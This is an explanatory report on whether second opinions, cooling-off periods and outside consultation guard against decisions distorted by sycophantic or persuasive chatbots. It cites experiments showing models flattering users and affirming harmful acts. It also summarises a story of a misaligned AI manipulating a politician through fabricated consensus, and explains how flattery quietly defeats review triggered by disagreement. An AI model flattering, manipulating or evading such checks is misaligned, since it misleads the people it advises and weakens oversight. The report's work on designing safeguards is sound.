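# Independent human review of consequential decisions made on AI advice

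## What the safeguard is and what it is meant to prevent

Independent human review of AI-advised decisions is a procedural safeguard. An AI-advised decision is one that a person makes and is responsible for after consulting an AI system such as a chatbot. Under the safeguard, a serious AI-advised decision takes effect only after someone outside the conversation has reviewed it, the person has discussed it with someone, or some time has passed. The safeguard does not change the AI's advice, but supporters hope the added step will catch decisions that flattery or persuasion has distorted. Most of the evidence on whether it would comes from medicine, consumer law and psychology laboratories, where people used second opinions and delays long before they could ask a chatbot for advice.

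In an invented case, Ruth has $80,000 in savings, and her friend Colin is opening a restaurant and has offered her a share in it for $60,000. She half liked the idea from the start. For three weeks she has spent her evenings discussing it with a chatbot, which has praised her thoughtfulness, drawn up the reasons in favour and helped her answer her own doubts. She has told nobody else, and she will transfer the money on Friday.

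The chatbot may be right, since some friends' restaurants do well. A rule that made Ruth wait two weeks, or speak to someone first, should be judged by whether it would leave people in her position better off overall.

### Sycophancy and persuasion

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea to a 2021 essay by Cotra, who compared some AI systems to people who will do whatever makes you happy in the short term. In 2022, Perez and colleagues noticed that language models tend to repeat a user's preferred answer. Sharma and colleagues defined sycophancy as a tendency to favor responses that match the user's beliefs over true ones, and this definition has become popular. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists financial harm and encouragement to act impulsively among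 the reported consequences.

Sharma's definition works best where there is a fact to get wrong, and Ruth's question has none, at least until the restaurant succeeds or fails. To cover such cases, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, use the term "social sycophancy" for a model affirming the user's actions, outlook or self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. If Ruth types that she is probably being foolish and the chatbot replies that she is being brave, it has disagreed with her and told her what she hoped to hear. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) drops factual error from the definition and defines sycophancy as affirmation that crowds out independent judgement or a correction that was due. This definition excludes politeness, warmth and real agreement.

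A chatbot may write the same reply whether it agrees with Ruth because the plan is good or because she likes it, and she has no good way to tell which from the conversation alone.

How agreement does damage is less obvious than it looks, because one might expect a sensible person to discount it. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, show that a perfectly rational person can still go astray. Their imagined user starts with some evidence, d₀, settles on a hypothesis, h\*, and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased source would reply with evidence drawn from the world as it is. A sycophantic one replies with evidence d₁ of the kind one would expect to see if h\* were true. The user, who does not know this, updates in the normal way:

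p(h | d₀, d₁) ∝ p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀)

The result of this update, averaged over many users and their hypotheses, is p(h | d₀), the same distribution they started with. The users as a group get no closer to the truth, but each grows steadily more confident in whichever hypothesis they started with.

Suppose, for illustration, that Ruth thinks it 60% likely that the restaurant is a sound investment, which is odds of 3 to 2, and that favourable facts turn up twice as often for sound restaurants as for unsound ones. Each favourable fact then doubles the odds, so three of them raise the odds to 12 to 1, or about 92%. But if the chatbot picked out favourable facts because she favoured the plan, she would have reached 92% just as easily with a bad restaurant. Her only mistake is about how the chatbot chose the evidence. She made it without vanity or wishful thinking, so thinking harder about the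 same evidence will not correct it.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or intends by communicating with them. It is objectionable only when it works through misrepresentation and the exploitation of known biases rather than through facts and sound reasoning. It differs from sycophancy in that a sycophantic adviser strengthens a leaning the user already has, whereas a persuasive adviser can create a new one. If Ruth had opened the first conversation by saying that Colin's offer made her uneasy, a sycophantic chatbot would have helped her write a kind refusal. A persuasive chatbot that favoured the deal would have tried to talk her out of her unease.

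An experiment in *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) suggests that sycophancy and persuasion are distinct. The researchers randomly assigned 616 people in the UK to talk aloud for about ten minutes with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since retired, or to record their own views with no AI. The topic was whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, rated on an 11-point scale. Relative to the recording group, a model instructed to hold the "not far enough" view moved opinions 0.96 points towards that view. A model given the opposite instruction moved them 0.38 points the other way, and one with no assigned stance moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough". Sycophancy appeared in 87% to 98% of the conversations, depending on the group, but had no detectable link with how far opinions moved. It was associated with a stronger feeling that the AI agreed with the speaker.

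Sycophancy also did not push people further in the direction they had started from, which is slightly at odds with the Batista and Griffiths model. The two may not actually conflict, because Frantzi and colleagues measured opinions, not confidence in them, and had few conversations free of sycophancy to compare against. In practice, Ruth's sense that the chatbot is on her side is almost no guide to whether it is changing her opinion.

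### The three devices

A **second opinion** is another person's judgement on the same question, given before the decision takes effect. Ruth might show Colin's accounts to an accountant and ask whether the share is worth $60,000. This is meant to supply a missing viewpoint. Cheng and colleagues observe that people often ask for advice in the hope of an outside or unbiased view. That makes sycophancy especially awkward here, because Ruth may believe the chatbot has already given her a second opinion.

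A **cooling-off period** is meant to guard against decisions made in a passing state of mind, such as excitement or a sense that the offer will vanish. It can be either a waiting period, which is a required delay before a decision can take effect, or a right to cancel, which lets the person undo the decision without penalty for a period afterwards. *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) describes waiting periods as separating choice from action in time, and gives as examples those for firearm purchases in several US states, sterilisation, marriage, divorce and adoption. Other laws let consumers cancel large purchases or contracts.

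Under a waiting period, Ruth's money stays in her account for the fortnight. With a right to cancel, Colin already has the money, so Ruth must tell a friend that she has changed her mind, and he may have spent it on ovens by then. Neither arrangement helps much if the leaning is still there when the time runs out, as it may be if she spends the fortnight talking to the chatbot.

**External consultation** is a required or prompted conversation with an outside adviser or a trusted person, who need not approve the decision. It is meant to counter isolation. Ruth's sister knows nothing about restaurants and could not usefully judge the accounts, but she knows Ruth, and might ask why nobody has heard about this before. The AI may also worsen isolation, as the title of *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests, and if so, the people who most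 need the conversation will be the least inclined to start it.

None of these devices, as defined, lets anyone overrule Ruth. An advisory review works only if she is willing to change her mind, and she can take the accountant's objections straight back to the chatbot and ask for rebuttals. A veto would stop her even if she remained unconvinced, but it would also give someone else control over an adult's money, and Ruth would have no way around it if the reviewer were wrong.

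### What "independent" can mean

At its weakest, independence means only that a different person gives the opinion. It can also mean that this person has different information, has no stake in the outcome, or has not seen the AI's answer. In a blind review, the reviewer forms a second opinion without seeing the AI's advice or which way the first person is leaning.

A reviewer can easily be independent in one sense and not in another. An accountant who reads only the summary the chatbot wrote for Ruth is a different person from Ruth but has the same information. Colin's business partner has excellent information but also a large stake. The sister has neither the summary nor a stake, but she may put the question to the same chatbot.

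*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) illustrates this last possibility with a fictional story. An AI wants a politician to distrust a longtime adviser. The politician hears the claim from the AI, then finds apparent support for it in a remark by the chief of staff, a think-tank report and a flood of constituents' emails. Six sources seem to agree, but all of them trace back to the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives the weakest counterarguments it can find. The story assumes an AI far more capable and more hostile than Ruth's, but its point about counting sources holds without either assumption, because two people who consult the same system can share its mistakes.

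Hiding the chatbot's argument from reviewers also has a drawback. It keeps them from being misled by the argument, but also from pointing out its flaws.

### Which decisions, and who imposes the rule

How consequential a decision is depends on how large the possible loss is relative to what the person can bear, how hard the decision is to undo, and how far it affects other people. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, drew a similar distinction for companies. The Los Angeles Times, in *Amazon CEO Jeff Bezos shares thoughts on corporate culture, decision-making and failure* (2016), quoted his view that "one-way doors" call for slowness and consultation, while people should make reversible decisions much faster. He thought using one process for both was a common mistake. Ruth's transfer is three-quarters of her savings, and once Colin has spent it she is unlikely to get it back. If she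 has a husband who is counting on the same money for his retirement, the loss is his as well.

Reversibility also bears on the choice of device, since a right to cancel is worthless for an operation that a surgeon has already performed.

Ruth could impose the requirement on herself by instructing her bank, in a calm month, to hold any transfer above $10,000 for a week. An employer could impose it on staff who make decisions for the firm. The chatbot's provider could build in a prompt to talk to someone. Providers are well placed to do this because they alone can see the conversation, but their incentives are poor because participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A legislature could also write the requirement into law, as several already have for particular transactions. A law would have the widest reach, but Ruth's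 bank can't tell that a chatbot was involved in a transfer, so the rule might have to cover every transfer of that size, including those of people who never asked an AI anything.

### Where the proposal comes from

Part of the idea is old. English courts have long dealt with cases in which a wife, under her husband's influence, pledged the family home as security for his business debts. Estates Gazette's *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge and conjoined appeals* summarises the remedy: someone must make the risks clear to the wife and advise her to take independent legal advice. By the same account, the solicitor's task is to try to make sure that she understands the nature and effect of the transaction. The House of Lords (2001) gave judgment on these appeals and several like them. In the terms used here, the independent advice is external consultation, prompted by a worry that one trusted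 person's influence will keep other views from being considered.

The newer part comes from writers on AI safety who expect AI systems to become very persuasive. Kori's *Methods of defense against AGI manipulation* proposes rules for people who operate highly advanced AI. Two operators work on the same question and record their findings separately, and serious discrepancies trigger a further check. A panel, preferably of people with different worldviews, discusses every proposal the AI makes. Sessions last at most 30 minutes and total at most two hours a day. Kori offers these as reasoned precautions and reports no trial of them.

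Such writers have in mind an AI that is trying to mislead, not a chatbot that is too eager to please. The distinction matters because a procedure that copes with careless flattery might fail against a system that anticipates the reviewer and prepares Ruth to dismiss him. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* itself expresses doubt about precautions, partly because people who add friction by distrusting a very capable AI will move more slowly than those who trust it, and may lose out to them.

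### How to judge it

Three quantities decide whether the safeguard is worth having: the bad decisions it prevents, the good decisions it wrongly stops or delays, and what it costs to run. For a single case they combine as

net benefit = b × s × L − (1 − b) × f × G − c

where b is the share of decisions that are bad, s the share of bad ones that the review stops, L the loss avoided each time, f the share of good ones that it wrongly stops, G the gain forgone each time, and c the cost of a review.

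Suppose that a bad investment loses the whole $60,000, a good one would have earned $15,000, and a review costs $500. Suppose also that review stops 30% of the bad investments and 10% of the good ones. If 30% of the people in Ruth's position are about to make a bad investment, the rule gains $3,850 per person. If only 5% are, it loses $1,025 per person. The figures are invented, but in general a review rule can go from a gain to a loss when fewer people are making a mistake, so a study that reports only the mistakes caught cannot show whether the rule is worthwhile. *Regulation for Conservatives*, a 2003 article by Camerer and colleagues, introduced the term "asymmetric paternalism" for rules that greatly help people who are making a mistake and do very little harm to everyone else.

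These quantities are hard to observe. Researchers can count how often a second opinion differs from the first, or how often people change their minds after a delay, but a changed decision is a prevented mistake only if the first decision was wrong. For investments like Ruth's, finding that out may take years. Counting stopped decisions also does not measure the harm caused by delay. If Colin needs the money by Friday to secure his lease, a fortnight's wait ends the deal whatever Ruth decides.

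## When a second judge should help, in theory

The oldest answer comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, who in 1785 worked out how often a majority vote picks the correct one of two options. His theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states it, has two conditions. Each judge must be right more than half the time, and one judge being right must not make another more or less likely to be right. If both hold, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and a very large group is almost never wrong.

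If three people judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, all three will be right in 34.3% of cases and exactly two in 44.1%, so the majority will be right in 78.4%. With five people, the majority will be right in 83.7%. But if each person is right only 40% of the time, the majority of three will be right in 35.2% of cases, which is worse than asking one of them.

Ruth's choice fits the theorem fairly well. The theorem requires a right answer that does not depend on who votes, but nobody has to know it in advance. Ruth can invest or not, and one of the two will leave her better off, although nobody can yet say which.

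The condition about competence is easy to neglect. If Ruth is right 70% of the time and two friends who know nothing about restaurants vote by guessing, the majority vote is right only 60% of the time. Her sister may still be worth talking to because she knows Ruth, but that isn't a reason to give her a vote.

Judges who never influence one another may still not be independent, because they can make the same mistakes if they saw the same evidence or learned the same way of thinking about it. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved that when jurors share the same evidence, adding more of them raises the majority's accuracy only up to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the chatbot's summary of Colin's business is misleading 15% of the time, the majority of a hundred competent accountants who read nothing else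 will be right about 85% of the time, even if they never confer.

Condorcet's theorem also concerns majorities, and a single second opinion does not create one. If Ruth and one accountant are each right 70% of the time, independently, they will agree in 58% of cases and be right in 84% of those. In the other 42%, one of them is right, but their answers alone don't show which. The disagreement is a useful warning, but it improves accuracy only if it is then handled sensibly.

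### Two ways to combine a human and an AI

One procedure for dealing with disagreement is the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a human and an AI judge separately and a second human decides only if they disagree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, compare it with the usual arrangement, in which the AI advises and the human decides. They give a formula for the accuracy of each. With H for the probability that a human is right and A for the probability that the AI is right, the tree's accuracy is

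H × A + H × (1 − A) × H + (1 − H) × A × H

The first term, H × A, covers cases where the first human and the AI are both right, so they agree and the second human isn't consulted. In the middle term, the first human is right, the AI is wrong, and the second human sides with the first. In the last term, the first human is wrong, the AI is right, and the second human sides with the AI. The formula treats both humans as equally accurate and all three judgements as independent.

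For AI as adviser the accuracy is

H × A + H × (1 − A) × (1 − F) + (1 − H) × A × R

Here R is the hit rate, the probability that a person who is wrong adopts correct advice from the AI. F is the false-alarm rate, the probability that a person who is right adopts wrong advice. A low R is under-reliance and a high F is over-reliance. The formula assumes that people whose answer already matches the AI's keep it.

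Suppose humans are right 70% of the time and the AI 80%. The tree's three terms are then 0.56, 0.098 and 0.168, which add up to 0.826. Berger and colleagues estimated from ten existing datasets that people adopted correct opposing advice 34% of the time and wrong opposing advice 20% of the time. With those rates, the adviser formula's terms are 0.56, 0.112 and about 0.082, which add up to about 0.754. A majority vote of three humans with no AI gives 0.784. In this example, adding advice from an AI that is more accurate than any of the humans helps less than adding two more humans, because the person receiving the advice so often ignores it.

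The two formulas differ only in who settles a disagreement. In the tree, a new person picks the right side 70% of the time, whichever side that is. An advised person has already taken a side and, when that side is wrong, gives it up only 34% of the time. To match the tree's accuracy while still following wrong advice 20% of the time, people would have to adopt correct opposing advice about 64% of the time.

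The adviser formula can also describe advice from an accountant. If Ruth and the accountant are each right 70% of the time, and she treats the accountant's advice as people in those datasets treated an AI's, her accuracy rises from 70% to about 72.9%. People may accept human advice more readily than AI advice. Still, an advisory second opinion gives her only part of the gain she would get from a majority of three.

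Adding human judges can also lower accuracy. If each human is right 70% of the time, the tree beats the AI alone only while the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. Above that, the second human overrules correct answers too often, and following the AI would be more accurate on average. Human review of a very capable AI therefore has to be justified by something other than average accuracy. For example, a few mistakes may do much more harm than the rest, or the AI may be unreliable in particular circumstances, such as when it flatters the person it advises.

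The humans' judgements are also not fully independent. If they were, the second human would be as accurate on disputed cases as on any others. In the datasets, when the AI was wrong and the first human right, the second human sided with the first only 47% of the time. Presumably some cases mislead both people and AI systems. The tree was still more accurate than AI advice in all ten datasets, mostly because the AI was right much more often than it was wrong.

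### An AI that copies the human

Both formulas assume that the AI's answer does not depend on the human's, which is not true of a sycophantic AI. Let *s* now be the probability that the AI repeats the human's answer (*s* meant something else in the earlier formula for net benefit). Otherwise, the AI judges independently and is right 80% of the time, as before. The figures that follow are this report's own calculations, not results from Berger and colleagues.

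When the AI copies, it agrees with the human, nobody calls the second human, and the outcome is as good as the first human's judgement, 0.70. When it does not copy, the tree works normally. Its accuracy is therefore

s × 0.70 + (1 − s) × 0.826

| Copying probability *s* | Accuracy of the tree | Cases that reach a second human | Chance the human is right when the AI agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.826 | 38% | 90% |
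| 0.5 | 0.763 | 19% | 78% |
| 1 | 0.700 | 0% | 70% |

At *s* = 1, the procedure still formally exists but never triggers a review. An auditor would see staff and AI agree in every case, and might well take this as a sign that both were doing well.

Part of the fall comes from the AI becoming less accurate, since it now copies a less accurate human. At *s* = 0.5 its accuracy is 75%. But an independent AI with 75% accuracy would still give the tree an accuracy of 0.805. The further drop to 0.763, about two-thirds of the total fall, comes from the AI making its mistakes on the same cases as the human. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) use a similar copying model in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, but hold the AI's overall accuracy fixed. They also find that the tree is less useful as the AI's and the human's answers become more correlated.

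Review triggered by disagreement therefore fails when the AI flatters the user, and fails most when the flattery is worst. Review required in every case avoids this weakness. If two more people judge Ruth's question without seeing the AI's answer, and the majority of the three decides, accuracy is 0.784 whatever the value of *s*, provided that the flattery has not changed Ruth's own answer. This is more accurate than the tree when *s* exceeds one-third, but it takes more people. Even if the third person is called only when the first two disagree, the majority uses an average of 2.42 people per decision, counting Ruth, compared with 1.38 for the tree with an independent AI.

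The last column of the table is relevant to what Ruth herself should conclude. If the AI is independent, its agreement is good evidence, and she could reasonably become 90% confident. If it is a complete flatterer, she has learned nothing and should stay at 70%. If she cannot tell which she has, she may become 90% confident even when the AI is a flatterer, an error that Batista and Griffiths describe. She will then see little reason to pay an accountant.

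No measurement gives *s* directly for real systems, but Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) come fairly close in *Pander Score*. They wrote prompts about 349 factual propositions, varying how strongly the user seemed to believe each one without adding new evidence, and used other models to judge how strongly each reply supported the proposition. The score is the slope of the reply's support on the user's apparent belief, both in log-odds, multiplied by 100. A score of 20 means that the reply's support shifts about a fifth as far as the user's apparent belief. In conversation, the flagship models of August 2026 ranged from about zero for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to 28 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. When the user set a task that took the claim for granted, scores ranged from 17 to 70, and Claude Fable 5 rose to 19.

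A model can shift every answer slightly toward the user's view without ever reversing one, so a slope is not a copying probability. But the finding that flattery varies greatly between systems and between ways of asking still applies. Ruth asked her chatbot whether the restaurant was a good idea, and also had it draw up the reasons in favour. The second request is much closer to the kind on which every model in the study deferred more.

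A persuasive AI defeats the same trigger in the opposite way, by getting the human to copy the AI. If Ruth talks to it before she forms a view, they will agree and nobody will call the second human. With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the tree's accuracy falls only from 0.826 to 0.80. But if the AI is trying to mislead her on this question, she could lose the whole investment. The tree requires the first human to judge alone, but most people who consult a chatbot do so because they have not yet made up their minds.

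An easier fix than reviewing everything would be to get the AI's answer before revealing which answer the human wants. If this were a work decision, Ruth's employer could give a neutral description of the deal to a fresh session and compare the answer with the one Ruth got. This should lower *s*, but only to the extent that the description is neutral. Ruth probably shouldn't write it after three weeks of enthusiasm about the deal.

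### Reviewers who share the AI's mistakes

A required review avoids the effect of *s* only if the reviewers stay independent of the AI. Suppose a completely sycophantic chatbot has endorsed Ruth's answer, and both reviewers read its argument, each adopting its conclusion half the time and judging independently otherwise. By the same arithmetic as before, the majority's accuracy falls from 0.784 to 0.721, which removes most of the benefit of adding the two reviewers.

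The figure of one half is invented, but there is evidence that seeing an AI's answer influences experts' judgments. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. The AI's number had almost as much weight in the final estimate as the expert's own earlier one. The advice improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases a wrong suggestion overturned an assessment the expert had originally got right. The AI's number had more influence under time pressure, which reviewers with a long queue are also likely to face.

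AI reviewers show a similar effect. In the 2026 paper *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, an AI judge corrected 11% of wrong labels when its instructions included an earlier verdict and 22% when they did not. On a separate set of cases, adding a wrong earlier verdict cut the judge's accuracy from 76% to 68%. The instructions also differed in other ways, so the earlier verdict may not account for the whole change.

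A reviewer who never sees Ruth's conversation may still put the same question to a chatbot. If it uses the same model, he may get much the same mistake. A different company's model is only a limited safeguard, because different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

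In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions about events whose outcome is now known. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The models, which included GPT-4o, were already old, but given the trend that Kim and colleagues found, newer ones may well be no more diverse.

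Asking many models and taking a vote may not fix this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested the approach with 15 models. The majority was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. Condorcet's condition failed in this test, and it is likely to fail for a human reviewer who polls three chatbots before signing off.

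Spiro also looked for signs that human forecasters had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and found no clear signs after accounting for the forecasters' general movement towards the truth. These forecasters were unusually skilled and considerably more accurate than the models, and the study had little power to detect a small effect. Still, the result suggests that reviewers who know their subject can have access to AI without adopting its mistakes.

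Hiding the AI's argument still stops the reviewer from finding errors in it, a drawback the formulas leave out. An accountant who never sees the chatbot's revenue forecast cannot point out that it assumes a full restaurant every Monday. A reviewer can avoid most of this problem by writing down a verdict before reading the argument. The blind verdict stays on record, so any change of mind is visible.

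### What a veto does

In many reviews, the reviewer can only approve or block a proposed action, rather than choose between two answers. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied how an organisation's structure affects two kinds of error, rejecting good projects and accepting bad ones. They call an organisation a hierarchy if a proposal needs approval at every level, and a polyarchy if one approval is enough.

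Suppose one judge approves 80% of good proposals and 30% of bad ones. If a proposal needs approval from two such judges, deciding independently, 64% of the good ones pass (0.8 × 0.8) and 9% of the bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). If approval from either judge is enough, 96% of the good ones pass and 51% of the bad ones.

| Rule | Good proposals that pass | Bad proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% |
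| Both must approve | 64% | 9% |
| Either may approve | 96% | 51% |

The veto removes more than two-thirds of the bad proposals that one judge would have let through, but also a fifth of the good ones. With a third approver, under 3% of bad proposals and 51% of good ones would pass. Changing the number of approvers reduces one error only by increasing the other, unless the judges also get better at telling good proposals from bad.

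Whether the trade is worth making depends on the stakes. With the earlier figures for people in Ruth's position ($60,000 lost on a bad investment, $15,000 forgone on a good one and $500 for a review), a second approver pays off if more than about 8% of the plans that reach them are bad. For a company choosing among experiments that cost little if they fail and could gain a lot if they succeed, the same veto would probably do harm. Sah and Stiglitz's later paper, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988), adds the cost of evaluation, which limits how many judges are worth having even when each one improves the decision.

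The 9% also assumes that the two judges make mistakes independently. If the 30% of bad proposals that the first judge approves are the ones with a well-written case behind them, the second judge will tend to approve them too. If the second judge approves 80% of those, 24% of bad proposals get through and the veto achieves very little. A chatbot that writes a polished case for every bad plan would make both judges more likely to approve the same bad proposals.

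An AI that approves every proposal has a different effect from one that agrees with every user. Berger and colleagues note that if the AI in a hybrid confirmation tree always answers yes, the tree becomes a polyarchy. The first human's approval is confirmed immediately, while a refusal goes to a second human, who may reverse it. In the example above, the share of bad proposals that pass would rise from 30% to 51%. An organisation that installed the tree as a safeguard could end up getting second opinions only on its refusals. If the AI always answers no, the tree becomes a hierarchy, and every proposal needs two human approvals.

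### Rare errors, and which decisions to send for review

If the harm the safeguard is meant to prevent is rare, as it may be, even a reviewer who seems accurate can stop mostly sound decisions. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 AI-advised decisions are badly distorted, and that a reviewer catches 80% of these while wrongly stopping 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 decisions, the reviewer stops 8 badly distorted ones and about 500 sound ones, so fewer than 2% of the stopped decisions are badly distorted.

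At Ruth's stakes, this would lose about $12 million overall. The 8 catches save $480,000, but wrongly stopping sound decisions forgoes about $7.5 million, and 10,000 reviews at $500 each cost another $5 million. A reviewer who finds 60 false alarms for every real problem may also stop looking hard, and people who have had sound plans blocked will learn to get round the review.

A more accurate reviewer would help, but only to a limited extent. Even one who stopped just 1% of sound decisions would still stop about 100 of them for every 8 bad ones. Changing which decisions reach the reviewer is usually more effective.

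Suppose a rule picks out 200 of the 10,000 decisions, including 7 of the 10 distorted ones. The same reviewer now catches between 5 and 6 bad decisions and stops about 10 sound ones. Compared with reviewing every decision, this misses two or three more bad ones but avoids about 490 false alarms and 98% of the cost of reviewing. At Ruth's stakes, the result is a gain of roughly $90,000. To break even, the rule would have to select a group in which at least one decision in 39 is bad, compared with one in 1,000 overall, which would be difficult for a simple rule.

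The safer signals for when to review a decision are those that do not depend on the AI's answer, such as the size of the transaction and the difficulty of reversing it. Disagreement between the human and the AI is easy to observe, but a flattering AI will agree with the human in the very cases that matter. Size and irreversibility do not show that a decision is more likely to be distorted, but a distorted one will cost more, which can justify review at a lower base rate. If the possible loss were $600,000 instead of $60,000, and everything else stayed the same, review would break even at about one bad decision in 385.

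Distortion also seems more likely when a person has discussed the plan only with a chatbot, or has moved from doubt to certainty without any new information from outside the conversation. Such a person seems a better candidate for review than someone who asked the chatbot one question. Only the chatbot's provider is in a position to notice that shift from doubt to certainty, and an unnecessary suggestion to talk to someone does far less harm than an unnecessary veto.

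The type of check should therefore depend on how common bad decisions are. Where they are rare, a prompt or a short waiting period may be worth applying to everyone if delaying a good decision does little harm. A veto is justified only where bad decisions are fairly common or very harmful. These calculations also leave out the sentinel effect, in which people who expect a review may prepare better proposals or drop weak ones themselves.

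These results depend on the assumed rate of 10 in 10,000, which will differ between investments, medical choices and quarrels with relatives. An institution could try to estimate its own rate by reviewing a random sample of the decisions its rule does not flag. In the example, 3 of those 9,800 decisions are distorted, so a sample of 500 would most likely contain none. Finding none would suggest that the rule is not missing a great many bad decisions, but it would not rule out a few disastrous ones.

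## What AI advice does to people's decisions

Experiments can show whether AI advice makes decisions worse, and records of real conversations give some idea of how often that might happen. The experimental results seem to contradict one another, partly because the experiments compare AI advice with different things.

### Advice that agrees with the user

Cheng and colleagues, who published their final results in *Science* in March 2026, first measured how often 11 AI models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than humans. In 2,000 of the test cases, users of a Reddit forum had voted that the person describing a dispute was in the wrong. The models affirmed that person's behaviour in 51% of these cases. They also affirmed 47% of a set of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto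 a piece of work.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the US. They preregistered all three, fixing their hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. In two, people imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

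People who received affirmation felt more in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and half a point in the real ones. When they wrote to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval.

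These effects are large for a single conversation, but they are measured against a disapproving AI. Cheng and colleagues had no group that received neutral advice or no advice, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves. They considered a neutral reply, but found that people often read it as agreement. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved well, so the disapproving chatbot gave them bad advice. Most of the outcomes were ratings and intentions, so the experiments don't show what people went on to do.

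Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on them. A warning label is therefore unlikely to replace a second opinion. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which almost any friend could ask about.

Batista and Griffiths tested their model of a misled but rational user with a number game that has a right answer. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and after each of the first two guesses a chatbot gave them another sequence. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" learns little from 8-10-12, which fits the guess, but a lot from 2-8-14, which rules it out.

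| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Whatever GPT-5.1 chose by default | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Sequences chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |

Among people who used the ordinary chatbot, 94% were wrong, yet they became slightly more confident. People did about as badly with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to confirm every guess. A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking but had no instructions about which sequences to show, and 11.8% of them found the rule. In this game, the choice of sequences seems to have mattered more than the praise.

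The difference between the confirming and contradicting sequences (8.4% versus 14.1%) could be due to chance. About 16% of people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group, which may have distorted the comparison of confidence. The game also had low stakes, and no group played it without a chatbot.

### Advice compared with no advice

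*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) included the comparison that the other two experiments lack. The researchers gave about 1,500 US adults ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30 that economists often study. These included dividing money between a savings account and a fund, estimating a tax bill, and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. People first indicated which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chatbot, an ordinary chatbot, or one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The conversations lasted about three minutes.

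The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. Of the considerations it raised, 62% favoured the person's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended closer together, whereas reinforcing their leanings should have moved them further apart.

Without a chatbot, the average choices of the two sides were 1.03 standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation measures how much choices typically vary.) After people used the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, because each side had moved about 0.1 towards the other. In tasks with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. People also became more certain of their choices in every kind of task. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann asked to predict the effect, 82.3% expected the gap to widen.

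The size of the effect depends somewhat on the analysis. Three of the tasks offered only two options, so people who leaned one way could hardly move further in that direction. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choices in those three tasks, the narrowing fell from 0.22 to 0.13 standard deviations. A narrower gap is also not always an improvement, because in tasks that depend on personal preference, such as how much to give away, someone may have been right to begin with.

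The more sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on the gap compared with no chatbot. Sycophancy therefore cancelled the benefit of the advice but did not leave people worse off than if they had decided alone.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Advice compared with | Kind of decision | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A disapproving AI | Personal disputes | More conviction, less willingness to make amends |
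| Batista and Griffiths | An AI giving random or contradicting examples | Finding a hidden rule | Fewer correct answers, more confidence |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | 30 economic decisions | Weaker initial leanings, more accuracy, more confidence |

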